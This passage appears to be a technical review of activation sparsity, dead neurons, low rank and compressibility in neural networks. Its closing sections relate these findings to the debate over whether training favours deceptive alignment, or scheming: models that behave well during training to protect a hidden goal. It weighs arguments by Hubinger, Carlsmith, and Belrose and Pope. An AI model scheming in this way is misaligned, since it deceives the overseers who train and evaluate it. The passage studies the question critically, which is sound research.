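Researchers measure activation sparsity in models with smooth activation functions by finding how many neurons they can ignore on each token without reducing performance much. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, ranked the neurons of Llama 2 7B by the size of their output. Ignoring the smallest 70 per cent lowered average benchmark performance by about 1 per cent, while ignoring 95 per cent lowered it by more than 5 per cent.

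Luo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsing Law*, applied a similar rule throughout training, ignoring as many neurons as they could without raising perplexity by more than 1 per cent. They trained gated models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters. As the models saw more data, the share of active neurons fell towards a limit with ReLU and rose towards one with SiLU. For a larger ReLU model, with 2.4 billion parameters, the limit was 6.48 per cent.

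This contrast is hard to explain by weight decay or gradient noise removing neurons. ReLU-gated and SiLU-gated units have the same rescaling symmetry between the linear branch and the output, so a strong push toward vanishing neurons should make both types sparser over time. The results fit better with an effect of the activation function, since ReLU, unlike SiLU, can switch a neuron off completely.

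Findings differ on how model size affects sparsity. Luo and colleagues compared models with similar ratios of width to depth and found that the limit hardly changed with size. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured the highest share of activations they could set to zero while keeping 99 per cent of a model's accuracy. This share was generally higher for larger models in the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, but it partly reflects how much redundancy a model has.

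The tolerable share also varied between tasks. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked tokens, it was about 51 per cent on one common-sense test and 83 per cent on another. The weights are the same in both tests, so vanished neurons can't explain the difference.

Recent models that use squared ReLU still have highly sparse activations. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *BitSparse* that 92.7 per cent of activations were zero in the feed-forward layers of Nemotron-H-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. In a model with 162 million parameters, the share of zeros rose from about 50 to 82 per cent during training.

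| Model | Activation function | Active neurons per token | A neuron counts as active if |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | ReLU | 3.0% | Its output is nonzero |
| ViT-B/16 | ReLU | 6.3% | Its output is nonzero |
| Cetin and colleagues, 1.5B | Gated ReLU | 16% | Its gate is nonzero |
| Zhu and colleagues, 162M | Squared ReLU | 18% | Its output is nonzero |
| Nemotron-H-8B | Squared ReLU | 7.3% | Its output is nonzero |
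| Luo and colleagues, 2.4B | Gated ReLU | 6.5% (limit) | Ignoring the others raises perplexity by 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | SwiGLU | About 30% | Ignoring the others lowers performance by about 1% |

### Four explanations and the weights they predict

Neurons may be inactive because their weights have collapsed to zero, because their pre-activations have become permanently negative, or because they respond only to inputs missing from the sample. Sparse activation may also lower the loss directly. These explanations predict different weight norms.

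| Explanation | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse to zero | Near zero | Near zero | May continue, with a negligible output |
| Permanently negative | Ordinary at first, then shrink with decay | Shrink by the same factor | None |
| Reserved for rare inputs | Ordinary | Ordinary | Only on the rare inputs |
| Sparse firing lowers the loss | Ordinary, with a negative bias or a direction that most inputs oppose | Ordinary | On a small share of inputs |

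*Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the weights of certain small ReLU networks shrink to roughly zero when the labels are pure noise. In its experiments without biases, neurons could not avoid the noise by becoming inactive on every input, because the inputs were symmetric and a neuron that is inactive on x is active on −x. With a bias, a neuron can be inactive on both.

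Under AdamW, weight collapse is a less likely reason for a neuron to become inactive, because noisy gradients usually keep its weights near the noise floor. If a neuron's weights are far below the floor, it has probably received no gradients for a long time, which suggests that it became inactive before its weights shrank to almost zero.

A dead ReLU neuron, whose pre-activation is negative on every input, receives no gradient, so only weight decay still changes its weights. *Spec2Weights* (2026) proves that the neuron stays dead if its inputs stay the same and its bias shrinks by the same factor as its incoming weights.

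Under AdamW, a dead neuron's weight norms show roughly how long it has been dead. The 30,000-step run by Cetin and colleagues lasts about 1.5 decay timescales, so a neuron that died after 1,000 steps would end the run with about a quarter of the weight norm it had when it died. The ratio of its incoming to outgoing norm would not change after its death, because decay shrinks both norms by the same factor.

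The usual explanation for such deaths is that one unusual batch pushes a neuron so far negative that it can't recover. Wild and Anderson doubt this because few neurons became inactive during the first 8,000 steps, when they say the learning rate was highest. But if their cosine schedule covered the whole run, the learning rate was still above 99 per cent of its peak at step 50,000, so most deaths also happened at a high learning rate. A better argument from their results is that neuron use stabilised by about step 70,000, when the learning rate had barely fallen, whereas deaths caused by unusual batches should have continued at a similar rate.

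AdamW can sustain a neuron that fires extremely rarely. With the momentum settings of Cetin and colleagues, a single gradient after a long run of zero gradients moves a weight by up to about 5.8η in total, regardless of the gradient's size as long as it is well above ε. At λ = 0.1, decay removes 0.002η per step from a weight of 0.02, so one useful firing every 2,900 steps could maintain the weight. With a million tokens per step, that is one firing in about 3 billion tokens, and a sample of 20 million tokens would almost certainly not include it. This is a best case, because one token in such a large batch contributes little to the gradient and ε may matter.

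Some neurons are inactive for most of every text. For example, Voita and colleagues found neurons that fire only at the first few token positions, whatever the topic. But rare inputs probably don't explain most of the dead neurons in Rnj-1, because the same neurons were inactive on four different datasets. The masking experiment by Wild and Anderson is weaker evidence against this explanation, because masking a neuron that matters for one token in a billion would not visibly change average accuracy.

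The best-supported explanation for rare firing is that it directly helps lower the loss. The gradient lowers activations from the start of training, activation sparsity appears even with random data, and limiting the number of active neurons need not reduce accuracy. The same gradient could also explain some dead neurons, if it pushes their pre-activations so far negative that no input activates them. Those neurons should then have the weight norms expected of permanently negative neurons.

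### What the norms show so far

No published study appears to have compared the weight norms of dead and active neurons in a large language model. The closest result comes from *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which trained a GPT-2-style model with 30 million parameters on short stories. It counted a neuron as nearly unused if its outgoing norm was below a tenth of the average in its block. Giving neurons with weaker gradients less weight decay, while keeping the average decay unchanged, reduced the number of nearly unused neurons by 95 per cent and lowered the validation loss by 0.007 to 0.014 in every pair of runs.

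Weight decay can therefore cause near-collapse in a language model, and here it slightly harmed the model. But these runs used Adam with decay added to the gradient, not AdamW. Adam normalises their sum, so decay has a much stronger effect on neurons with weak gradients. As *Spec2Weights* notes, a weight with no other gradient moves by about the learning rate η per step, regardless of its size. At the peak learning rate of 0.002, a weight of 0.02 would reach zero in about 10 steps. AdamW at λ = 0.1 would need 5,000 steps to shrink it by a factor of 2.7.

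In long runs, AdamW can shrink weights that receive no gradient almost to zero. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) examined models with separate input and output embeddings. If a token never appears in the training text, its input embedding receives no gradient. Over about a million steps, weight decay reduced the norms of such embeddings to around 10⁻¹². Most of the corresponding output embeddings kept ordinary norms, because the softmax sends them a gradient at every step. Dead neurons also receive no gradient, so their weights should shrink similarly in an equally long run.

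The test is therefore most informative for short runs. If a run lasts less than one decay timescale, neurons that became permanently negative should still have more than a third of the weight they had when they stopped firing, whereas collapsed neurons should have almost none. After 40 timescales, both would be close to zero, and researchers would need saved checkpoints to tell whether a neuron stopped firing before its weights shrank. OPT's weights are public, so researchers could compare each neuron's norms with its firing rate without training a new model.

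## Other explanations of low rank and compressibility

Trained networks often work almost as well after researchers delete some of their weights or replace their matrices with lower-rank ones. Collapse is one possible explanation, but there are others. The data may have few strong directions, or the starting weights, depth, batch size or optimizer may favour low rank. In large models, the activations are much easier to compress than the weights, and activations can be low-rank even if the weights haven't collapsed.

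### Activations and weights

Low-rank compression replaces an m-by-n matrix with the product of an m-by-r matrix and an r-by-n matrix, which together have r(m + n) entries instead of mn. For a square matrix, this reduces the number of entries only if r is less than half the full rank, and a 20 per cent reduction requires discarding 60 per cent of the singular values.

Yu and Wu (2023), in *Compressing Transformers*, compared two ways of choosing which directions to keep. One keeps those with the largest singular values of the weights, and the other keeps those in which each layer's outputs vary most when the network runs on a small sample. They removed a third of the parameters from Swin-B, an image classifier, and a fifth from a language model with 247 million parameters. In each case they either kept half the directions in every layer or chose the number layer by layer. The table gives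 results before fine-tuning.

| Directions kept | Swin-B, accuracy | Language model, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 83.47% | 18.66 |
| Strongest in the weights, half in every layer | 74.30% | 29.76 |
| Strongest in the activations, half in every layer | 78.16% | 22.55 |
| Strongest in the weights, number chosen by layer | 80.24% | 122.41 |
| Strongest in the activations, number chosen by layer | 81.15% | 22.34 |

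Choosing by activations worked better every time. The perplexity of 122.41 exaggerates the difference, because Yu and Wu chose the numbers for each layer to suit the activation method.

A layer's outputs can have approximately low rank because its inputs do, even if its weights do not. Suppose the weight matrix is the 4-by-4 identity, and the inputs have variance 97 in one direction and 1 in each of the other three. All four singular values of the weights are equal, but 97 per cent of the output variance lies in one direction.

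By one measure, training has concentrated the weights of some transformers only slightly. *VeFA* (2025) reports that the top two thirds of singular directions hold more than 99 per cent of the energy (the sum of squared singular values) in the matrices of GPT-2 Medium and two other transformers. In a large square matrix of independent random entries, the top 77 per cent of directions hold that much.

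The choice of measure can also explain why *Metis* (2025) describes the weights of Llama 3 8B as dominated by a few singular values, while *SMoA* (2026) describes pretrained transformer weights as nearly full-rank.

### How far compression goes in language models

Most recent compression methods use activations to decide what to keep. *Swift-SVD* (2026) found that one such method did much better than truncating based on the weights alone at every compression level tested on Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model. Moderate compression still does noticeable damage, as *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression for Efficient LLM/VLM* (2025) reports for SVD-LLM, a widely used method of this kind.

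| Model | Parameters removed | Perplexity | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 5.11 | 64.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 7.70 | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 14.95 | 41.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 4.57 | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20% | 6.17 | 58.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 10.00 | 45.3% |

How far a model can be compressed before it breaks down depends on the method as well as the model. In *AA-SVD* (2026), SVD-LLM broke down on two Llama 3 models at 40 per cent compression, while the paper's own method still produced working models.

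Some of the redundancy lies between matrices rather than within them. *Sequential Functional Structured Tucker Compression for Large Language Model Attentions* (2026) reduced the attention projections of Qwen3-32B to a fifth of their size by compressing several matrices together. Perplexity rose from 7.61 to 9.22, whereas the best competing method raised it to 15.23. Across five models, joint compression gave 39 to 92 per cent lower perplexity than compressing each matrix separately with the same activation data. Matrices can share directions even if each has high rank and no two heads are copies of each other.

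Rank also varies across a network. *LoRAP* (2024) found that attention layers were closer to low rank than feed-forward layers in LLaMA models. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that effective rank fell in the last few layers of every pretrained model it compared. The models belonged to one architecture family but differed in size, language and training text. Because the drop appeared across languages, it probably comes from the architecture, the training method or statistics that languages share.

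### Strong directions in the data

For a linear layer with input x, the gradient from one example is δxᵀ, where δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. After SGD without weight decay, the weights are therefore

W = W₀ − η × (sum of all δxᵀ),

where W₀ is the initial matrix. If the inputs span only r directions, everything the layer has learned has rank r or less. W₀ still has full rank, so the data can limit what a layer learns without making the whole matrix low-rank. Weight decay can then erase the unused part of W₀.

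*Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) proves that low-rank inputs allow low-rank attention matrices, and that high-rank inputs, which it finds in text and images, lead to attention matrices that are hard to compress. The paper reports that compressing Chronos, a time-series forecasting model, cut memory use by 81.4 per cent and inference time by 65.4 per cent with no loss of accuracy. Comparable compression is not possible for Llama 2, which is also a transformer.

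Rank also depends on structure in the task. In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 images with either true or random labels. Both networks fit their training data perfectly, but the inner layers had much lower rank with true labels. Sparse activation, by contrast, appears even with random labels.

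### Small initial weights

Training from very small weights can learn directions one at a time. Take a two-layer linear network with balanced layers, inputs of variance 1 and half the squared error as the loss. If s is the strength of a direction in the data and p its current strength in the network, gradient flow gives

dp/dt = 2p(s − p).

Growth is slow while p is small, and slower still if s is small. If p starts at 0.0001, a direction with s = 1 reaches half its final strength at time 4.6, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. A direction with s = 0.1 takes until time 34.5. Between those times, the network is close to rank one. If both directions start at 0.05, the weak one is already at half its final strength, so the network never goes through this phase.

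*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) confirms in a simplified classification model that larger initial weights lead to higher final effective rank. In the two-layer example, low rank is only temporary, because the weak direction eventually catches up. If this mechanism dominated in large models, rank should fall early and rise later as training adds weaker directions.

*NuMuon* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) tracked stable rank in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3-style language model. Under AdamW, stable rank dropped sharply at the start of training and then levelled off. The early drop fits a pattern of a fall followed by a rise, but there was no clear later rise. The run used only 16.8 billion tokens, so a longer run could still show one.

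### Depth

Multiplying many matrices exaggerates differences between their singular values. If each of 12 aligned layers has singular values 1 and 0.8, the product's are 1 and about 0.07. The network's function is then nearly rank one, though no single layer is.

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* measured the effective rank of the output scores in a simplified model with 16 classes. The rank fell from 15 in the shallowest network to about 4 in very deep ones. Training often reached a low-rank solution even though a higher-rank one separated the classes by a larger margin.

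Depth also strengthens the effect of weight decay. In a linear network with L balanced layers, a direction of strength s adds

(λL/2) × s^(2/L)

to the decay penalty. With two layers, one direction of strength 1 costs the same as two of strength 0.5. With ten layers, the two weaker directions cost 74 per cent more. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) extends this idea to nonlinear networks and shows that, with infinite depth, a penalty on squared weights favours functions of low rank.

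Both arguments are weaker for transformers because skip connections keep the signal from passing through one long product of matrices and because the products within an attention head have only two factors.

### Small batches

Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, found a route to low rank that needs neither symmetry nor special data. The gradient from one example has rank one in a fully connected layer, so the gradient from a batch of B examples has rank B at most. Weight decay makes the weights forget old gradients. After n steps, the weights consist of at most nB rank-one pieces and a shrunken remnant of the older weights. Once the norms have settled, the weights are within a relative distance ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

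B × decay timescale × log(2/ε).

In one of their experiments, the layers were 10,000 neurons wide, the batch size was 6 and the decay timescale was 625 steps. For ε = 0.3, the bound is about 7,100, which is below full rank but not very restrictive.

The bound is too loose to be useful for a language model, because every token adds a rank-one term. Llama 2 7B was trained with about 4 million tokens per batch and a decay timescale of about 33,000 steps at its peak learning rate, so the bound is about 250 billion, far above the maximum rank of 4,096 for most of its matrices. AdamW weakens the argument further, because dividing each entry of a rank-one gradient by a different number can produce a full-rank update.

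The image-classifier experiments agree with the theory's predictions. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found lower rank with smaller batches, higher learning rates or stronger weight decay. Without decay, batch size made almost no difference. But every run lasted 500 passes through the data, so smaller batches also meant more steps and more total decay. With a learning rate of 0.005 and a λ of 0.006 in their formula, the first 60 passes would cover about 22 decay timescales with batches of 8 and 1.4 with batches of 128. The extra decay could therefore explain why batch size affected rank, and why it had almost no effect without decay. A better test would use the same number of steps for every batch size.

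### Random weights left in place

A weight matrix can also contain a random part that contributes little to the network's function. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) describes earlier studies that compared the spectra of trained weights with those expected of random matrices, and found that departures marked where a network had learned features. *SMoA* reports that the singular values of the key matrices in Llama 2 7B form a noise-like bulk with several outliers.

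The bulk can arise during training rather than remain from initialisation. Weight decay erases almost all of the initial weights in a run as long as Llama 2 7B's, so a random part of ordinary size must come mostly from later updates. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) derives a bulk with a long tail from SGD noise, which also pushes neighbouring singular values apart.

If the random part is useless, removing it should do little harm. Yunis and colleagues tested this in four networks, including an image classifier and a language model. Keeping only the larger half of the singular values in every matrix gave nearly full performance, while keeping only the smaller half did not. This test is lenient, however, because the larger half holds about 90 per cent of the energy even in a random square matrix.

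Pruning individual weights seems to rely on the same strong directions. When Yunis and colleagues kept only the largest weights of a trained VGG-16, the top singular directions survived. Deleting the same share of weights at random in each layer destroyed those directions. When they rewound the network to epoch 4 of 164 and retrained it with only the selected weights, it learned much better with the large weights than with the random selection.

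### Training with and without weight decay

The clearest comparisons come from small models that show grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later does well on new data. Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition. When they used 30 per cent of all possible examples and a weight decay of 1.0, the weights became low-rank just as the model began to generalise. Without decay, neither happened. When they used 90 per cent of the examples, the model generalised and its effective rank fell even without decay.

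The two low-rank solutions had different singular values. With more data and no decay, many stayed above 1 and the largest was bigger than in the run with decay, where most had shrunk almost to zero. Effective rank can fall either because strong directions grow or because weak ones shrink. Suppose a matrix has 100 singular values of 1, and effective rank is defined so that it equals the number of directions when all are equally strong. Its effective rank is then 100. If five values grow to 50, it falls to about 20, though the other 95 are unchanged. If those 95 then shrink to 0.01, it falls to about 5.

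*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) measured the query matrix of small transformers that learned to handle nested brackets. The three largest singular values started at 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. After 20,000 steps in one run with weight decay, the largest was 1.24 and the second was below 0.001. Without weight decay, the gap between the top two never exceeded 0.14. Most of the change came after the model had begun to generalise, so low rank can't have caused the generalisation in these runs.

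Weight decay lowers rank in these small models, as it does in larger networks, but it could do so by acting through symmetries, by removing the initial weights, or by changing how fast the weights rotate.

### Removing the symmetries

If symmetries cause the low rank, removing them should raise it. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, do this by adding a fixed set of small random numbers θ₀ to the weights θ before the network uses them. Training minimises

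loss(θ + θ₀) + γ‖θ‖²,

where γ sets the strength of decay. Decay now pulls the weights the network uses toward θ₀ instead of zero. Swapping two neurons changes the penalty, so identical neurons no longer stay identical. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this almost surely removes every mirror symmetry from the loss.

In standard training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removing the symmetries barely changed accuracy as long as the random numbers were small, so any collapse the symmetries cause in this network has little effect on its accuracy. Removing them mattered more where collapse was severe. In a four-layer network trained on MNIST with strong weight decay, ordinary training gave low-rank activations and poor accuracy, and removing the symmetries prevented both. When a network learned ten versions of MNIST in turn, its rank fell steadily under ordinary training but stayed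 nearly full without the symmetries.

In another experiment, Ziyin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 without labels, by having it recognise altered copies of the same image. In the last layer's output, 70 per cent of the directions had almost no variance. Removing the symmetries reduced that share to zero and raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on the output from 22.2 to 31.7 per cent. A classifier trained on the previous layer's output reached 46.8 per cent with or without the symmetries. Ziyin and colleagues attribute about half of the difference between the two layers to symmetry, but their figures give about 40 per cent.

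The rank results have a simple alternative explanation. A direction that receives no gradient now settles at its random value in θ₀ instead of at zero, and random matrices have full rank. The paper counted a direction as missing only if its variance was below 0.00001, so even a small random offset could remove it from the count. A weak random copy of earlier features could also help a classifier. Adding the same random numbers to an ordinary network after training would show how much of the gain comes from the numbers alone. Ziyin and colleagues leave tests on large language models to future work.

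### What Muon does to singular values

Muon is a recent optimizer that several developers have used for large language models. For each weight matrix, it keeps a running average of the gradients and sets all of that average's singular values to about 1 before updating the weights. If the average has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1, plain SGD moves the weights 100 times as far along the strongest direction as along the weakest, whereas Muon moves them about equally far along all three.

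The usual argument that weight decay lowers the rank of a matrix product relies on gradients that shrink as a direction weakens. Muon undermines this argument by cancelling that shrinkage, so weak directions should be harder for decay to remove.

Most measurements agree that Muon gives higher rank than AdamW or Adam:

- Andriianov and colleagues trained language models with several optimizers at an ordinary decay of 0.1. Muon and SOAP, another optimizer that uses matrix structure, ended with higher effective rank than the rest.
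- In *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026), Muon gave higher stable and effective rank than Adam in most layers of three networks that classify 3D shapes.
- *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* found that Muon preserved stable rank in both a small language model and a small vision transformer. It beat AdamW on language but lost on images, so higher rank is not always better.
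- *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) proves that Muon reaches a higher effective rank than Adam at the same loss in a simplified classification model.

Experiments that alter Muon's update suggest why. *Muon$^p$* (2026) gives strong directions a larger share of each update, and effective rank fell much faster during training. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* normalised only some of the update's singular values and found that limiting the largest ones contributed most to keeping the weight spectrum flat.

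Dolatabadi and colleagues nevertheless describe models trained with Muon, including the large models Moonlight and Kimi-K2, as strongly low-rank. They also find somewhat higher stable rank with Muon than with AdamW in the feed-forward layers of their own model, so the disagreement is mainly about what counts as low. They compare stable rank with its maximum, but even a large random square matrix has a stable rank of only about a quarter of the maximum.

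Their compression tests show that higher rank does not always make a model harder to compress. The table gives perplexity for Llama-3-style models with 1.8 billion parameters before and after three methods compressed them by 40 per cent. NuMuon, their variant of Muon, gradually restricts updates to the strongest quarter of their directions.

| Optimizer | Uncompressed | ASVD | SVD-LLM | Dobi-SVD |
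|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 18.75 | 718.71 | 27.94 | 28.83 |
| Muon | 15.39 | 1,443.55 | 26.39 | 20.44 |
| NuMuon | 17.56 | 20.56 | 19.18 | 18.63 |

Muon's perplexity rose more than AdamW's with SVD-LLM (71 against 49 per cent) but less with Dobi-SVD (33 against 54 per cent). The two optimizers also used different learning-rate schedules. NuMuon's perplexity rose by less than 10 per cent with both methods, though it was higher than Muon's before compression. Restricting the updates can therefore make a model much easier to compress without changing its symmetries.

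### The explanations side by side

Several of these causes can act together. For example, the data may determine which directions grow while decay clears away the rest.

| Explanation | What it alone predicts | What researchers have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Decay or noise acting through symmetries | Rank falls with stronger decay or noise and recovers without the symmetries | Decay lowers rank in many networks; removing symmetries raised it in small ones, but the random offset may explain part of this |
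| Few strong directions in the data | Rank follows the inputs and labels; unused initial weights remain | Random labels gave higher rank; a time-series model compressed far better than language models do |
| Small initial weights | Strong directions appear first, and rank rises later | Confirmed in simplified models; in a 0.6B language model, stable rank fell early and then levelled off |
| Depth | Deeper networks compute lower-rank functions, even if each matrix has high rank | Effective rank fell from 15 to about 4 in a simplified model; skip connections weaken the argument for transformers |
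| Small batches combined with decay | Smaller batches give lower rank, but only with decay | Seen in image classifiers, where smaller batches also meant more decay; the bound is empty for language models |
| Random weights left in place | A noise-like bulk that is cheap to remove | Llama 2 7B has such a bulk in its key matrices, but removing 20% of its parameters raised perplexity by half |
| Optimizer | Rank changes with the update rule, even with the same data, architecture and decay setting | Muon usually gives higher rank than AdamW; restricting its updates lowers rank and makes compression easier |

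## What this means for arguments that training favours simple solutions

Broken symmetries are one of several possible causes of low rank and sparsity. Some researchers nevertheless treat symmetry as a main reason why networks find simple solutions, and people in a separate AI safety debate use simplicity to predict what goals a trained model will have. To argue from symmetries to goals, one has to show that training reduces the number of neurons or directions a network uses, that a network using fewer of them computes a simpler function, and that a simpler function makes a particular goal or behaviour more likely.

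### The strong claim

Chen and colleagues write that SGD "drives overly expressive networks to much simpler subnetworks", and that this improves performance on new data. Their experiments show fewer independent neurons in many layers of two image classifiers, though weight decay may have caused much of this reduction. Their theory does not cover transformers, but they expect much of it to apply to them. Skip connections complicate the theory because neurons connected to them must meet stricter conditions to count as vanished or identical. Chen and colleagues believe this is why the share of independent neurons went up and down from layer to layer in ResNet-18.

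In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose more broadly that breaking and restoring symmetries is the main influence on how learning proceeds, how complex a model becomes and what its layers represent. They call a symmetry broken when the weights themselves are not symmetric, for example when two neurons differ, and restored when the neurons become identical. Symmetry then works like Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, because weight decay and noise keep neurons identical unless a difference helps the model fit the data. The model therefore ends up about as complex as its task.

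Some of the evidence for these arguments fits other explanations equally well. In a small network that started with nearly identical neurons, the loss fell in jumps at about the times when pairs of neurons separated. But identical neurons can't learn different features until they separate, so the two events would coincide whatever caused the separation. Two vision transformers with 80 million and 300 million parameters showed similar degrees of symmetry in their attention layers, but both were trained on ImageNet, so the shared task could explain the similarity.

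Ziyin and colleagues also conjecture that weight decay limits the number of different neurons in a layer, however wide it is. Decay keeps the weights within about 1/λ of zero, and neurons closer together than about λ merge, so only a finite number fit. Their simplest bound is of order λ⁻ⁿ for neurons with n weights. At λ = 0.1 and n = 4,096, this bound allows about 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ different neurons, so it sets no practical limit. They say a better bound does not grow with n, but they prove only a special case of the conjecture.

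The paper notes that symmetry usually needs weight decay, noise or another form of regularisation to have these effects, and that some of the effects can occur without symmetry. It suggests that a principle deeper than symmetry, such as topology, may explain the effects with or without symmetry.

### How simplicity enters the debate about AI goals

A model could behave well during training because it has a long-term goal other than the intended one and expects good behaviour to protect that goal until it can act on it. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, or scheming. A schemer and a model with the intended goal could behave identically in training. Both would then fit the training data equally well, so which one training produces would depend on which solutions it tends to find.

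Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that simplicity favours schemers. The argument treats a model as a body of knowledge, a planning method and a goal. Candidate models all need about the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ in complexity mainly through their goals. A model with the intended goal has to store a description of it, or a reliable pointer to it, and either may be long. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including the one with the shortest description. A schemer also needs extra computation to work out that cooperating serves its goal. Hubinger counts this against schemers but expects simplicity to matter more.

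This argument doesn't depend on parameter symmetries. Hubinger's evidence for a simplicity bias comes from grokking and from experiments that compared SGD with random sampling of weights. The strength of collapse in language models therefore doesn't settle whether the argument is correct.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses a notion of simplicity that is closer to collapse. Carlsmith's "parameter simplicity" depends on how many parameters the network uses to carry out a computation, whereas Hubinger measures the length of the program that would describe what the network does. An algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other tasks, so training should favour it. Carlsmith considers this the most convincing reason to think simplicity matters, but estimates that schemers gain very little from it.

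The estimate assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. But a schemer also has to understand the intended goal, so it saves parameters only on the pointer that picks out which concept is its goal. Picking one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

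Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject a related argument, the counting argument for scheming. As *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) explains, a counting argument infers that an outcome is likely because most possibilities lead to it. The version for scheming is that training will probably produce a schemer because many goals lead to scheming and few do not.

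Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. Almost all functions that fit those problems give wrong answers on the other 100 million or so, yet trained networks do generalise. They also describe networks that other researchers deliberately trained to fail on new data. These networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but performed at chance on the test set. Their weights were often close to those that SGD finds, so ordinary training avoids bad solutions even when they are nearby.

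Belrose and Pope make the same objection to simplicity arguments. A network that memorises its training data could output a constant everywhere else, which seems simpler than generalising, but training doesn't produce such networks.

In a reply to Belrose and Pope, Steven Byrnes argues that they should count programs or weight settings instead of functions. A simple function has a short specification, which leaves the remaining bits of a program free, so many programs implement it. Counting this way therefore favours simple functions and avoids the parody's conclusion that networks will fail to generalise. On this view, the counting and simplicity arguments are the same argument. Making it requires some knowledge of how many weight settings implement each function or goal.

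### How much of their capacity networks use

The evidence that training reduces the number of neurons or directions in use is strongest for image classifiers trained for many passes over the data with substantial weight decay. Large language models trained at ordinary settings keep nearly full-rank attention products. Some have many dead neurons, but collapse to zero is unlikely to be the cause.

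Measurements of memory also suggest that language models can use most of their size to store information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn. The amount a model stored rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, models memorised until they reached their capacity. With more text, they stored less about individual examples and began to generalise.

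Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter when small transformers memorised random labels. The figures depend on the data and the training method, but in each case capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

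If decay or noise allowed only a fixed number of distinct neurons, capacity would stop growing as models became larger. Capacity showed no sign of levelling off in the range tested. This linear growth doesn't rule out a constant share of collapsed neurons, though. If a fifth of the neurons vanished at every size, capacity would still rise in proportion to model size, but with a lower slope.

Random data are also a special test because every spare parameter can be used to store more of them. A network could fill its capacity with random data and still collapse on an easy task, as Ziyin and colleagues would expect. Ordinary text may not be easy in this sense. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store about 25 billion bits. Llama 2's training text has 2 trillion tokens. If each token contained one bit that the model could not predict from general patterns, the text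 would hold about 80 times as much as the model can store. We would then expect such a model to leave little capacity unused, which fits the near-full rank of related models.

### Fewer neurons and simpler functions

A network that uses fewer neurons can represent fewer functions, but the one it computes need not be simple. Take the function

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. It needs two neurons. Applying it ten times in a row needs 20 neurons and gives a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons can't produce that many pieces, but it can easily compute a straight line. Of the two, the larger network then computes the simpler function.

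Counting the neurons left after collapse is a poor way to compare functions, because merging identical neurons, for example, lowers the count without changing the function. Collapse affects the function when gradient noise or weight decay overcomes a useful gradient, or when collapse keeps the network from learning something later.

Hubinger's own evidence suggests that small networks don't necessarily learn simple solutions. Among language models trained to translate, the smallest ones that fit the training data almost perfectly had the worst loss on new data, and larger ones did better. Hubinger concludes that choosing the smallest network that fits selects for low computation rather than a short program. A push toward fewer neurons might then resemble what Hubinger calls a speed bias, which disfavours schemers. The comparison is loose, because a large network that loses neurons during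 training can end up different from a small one trained from scratch.

### Simplicity without collapse

Networks can favour simple functions before any training. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions that map seven binary inputs to one binary output. There are 128 possible input combinations and therefore 2¹²⁸ such functions. They drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced.

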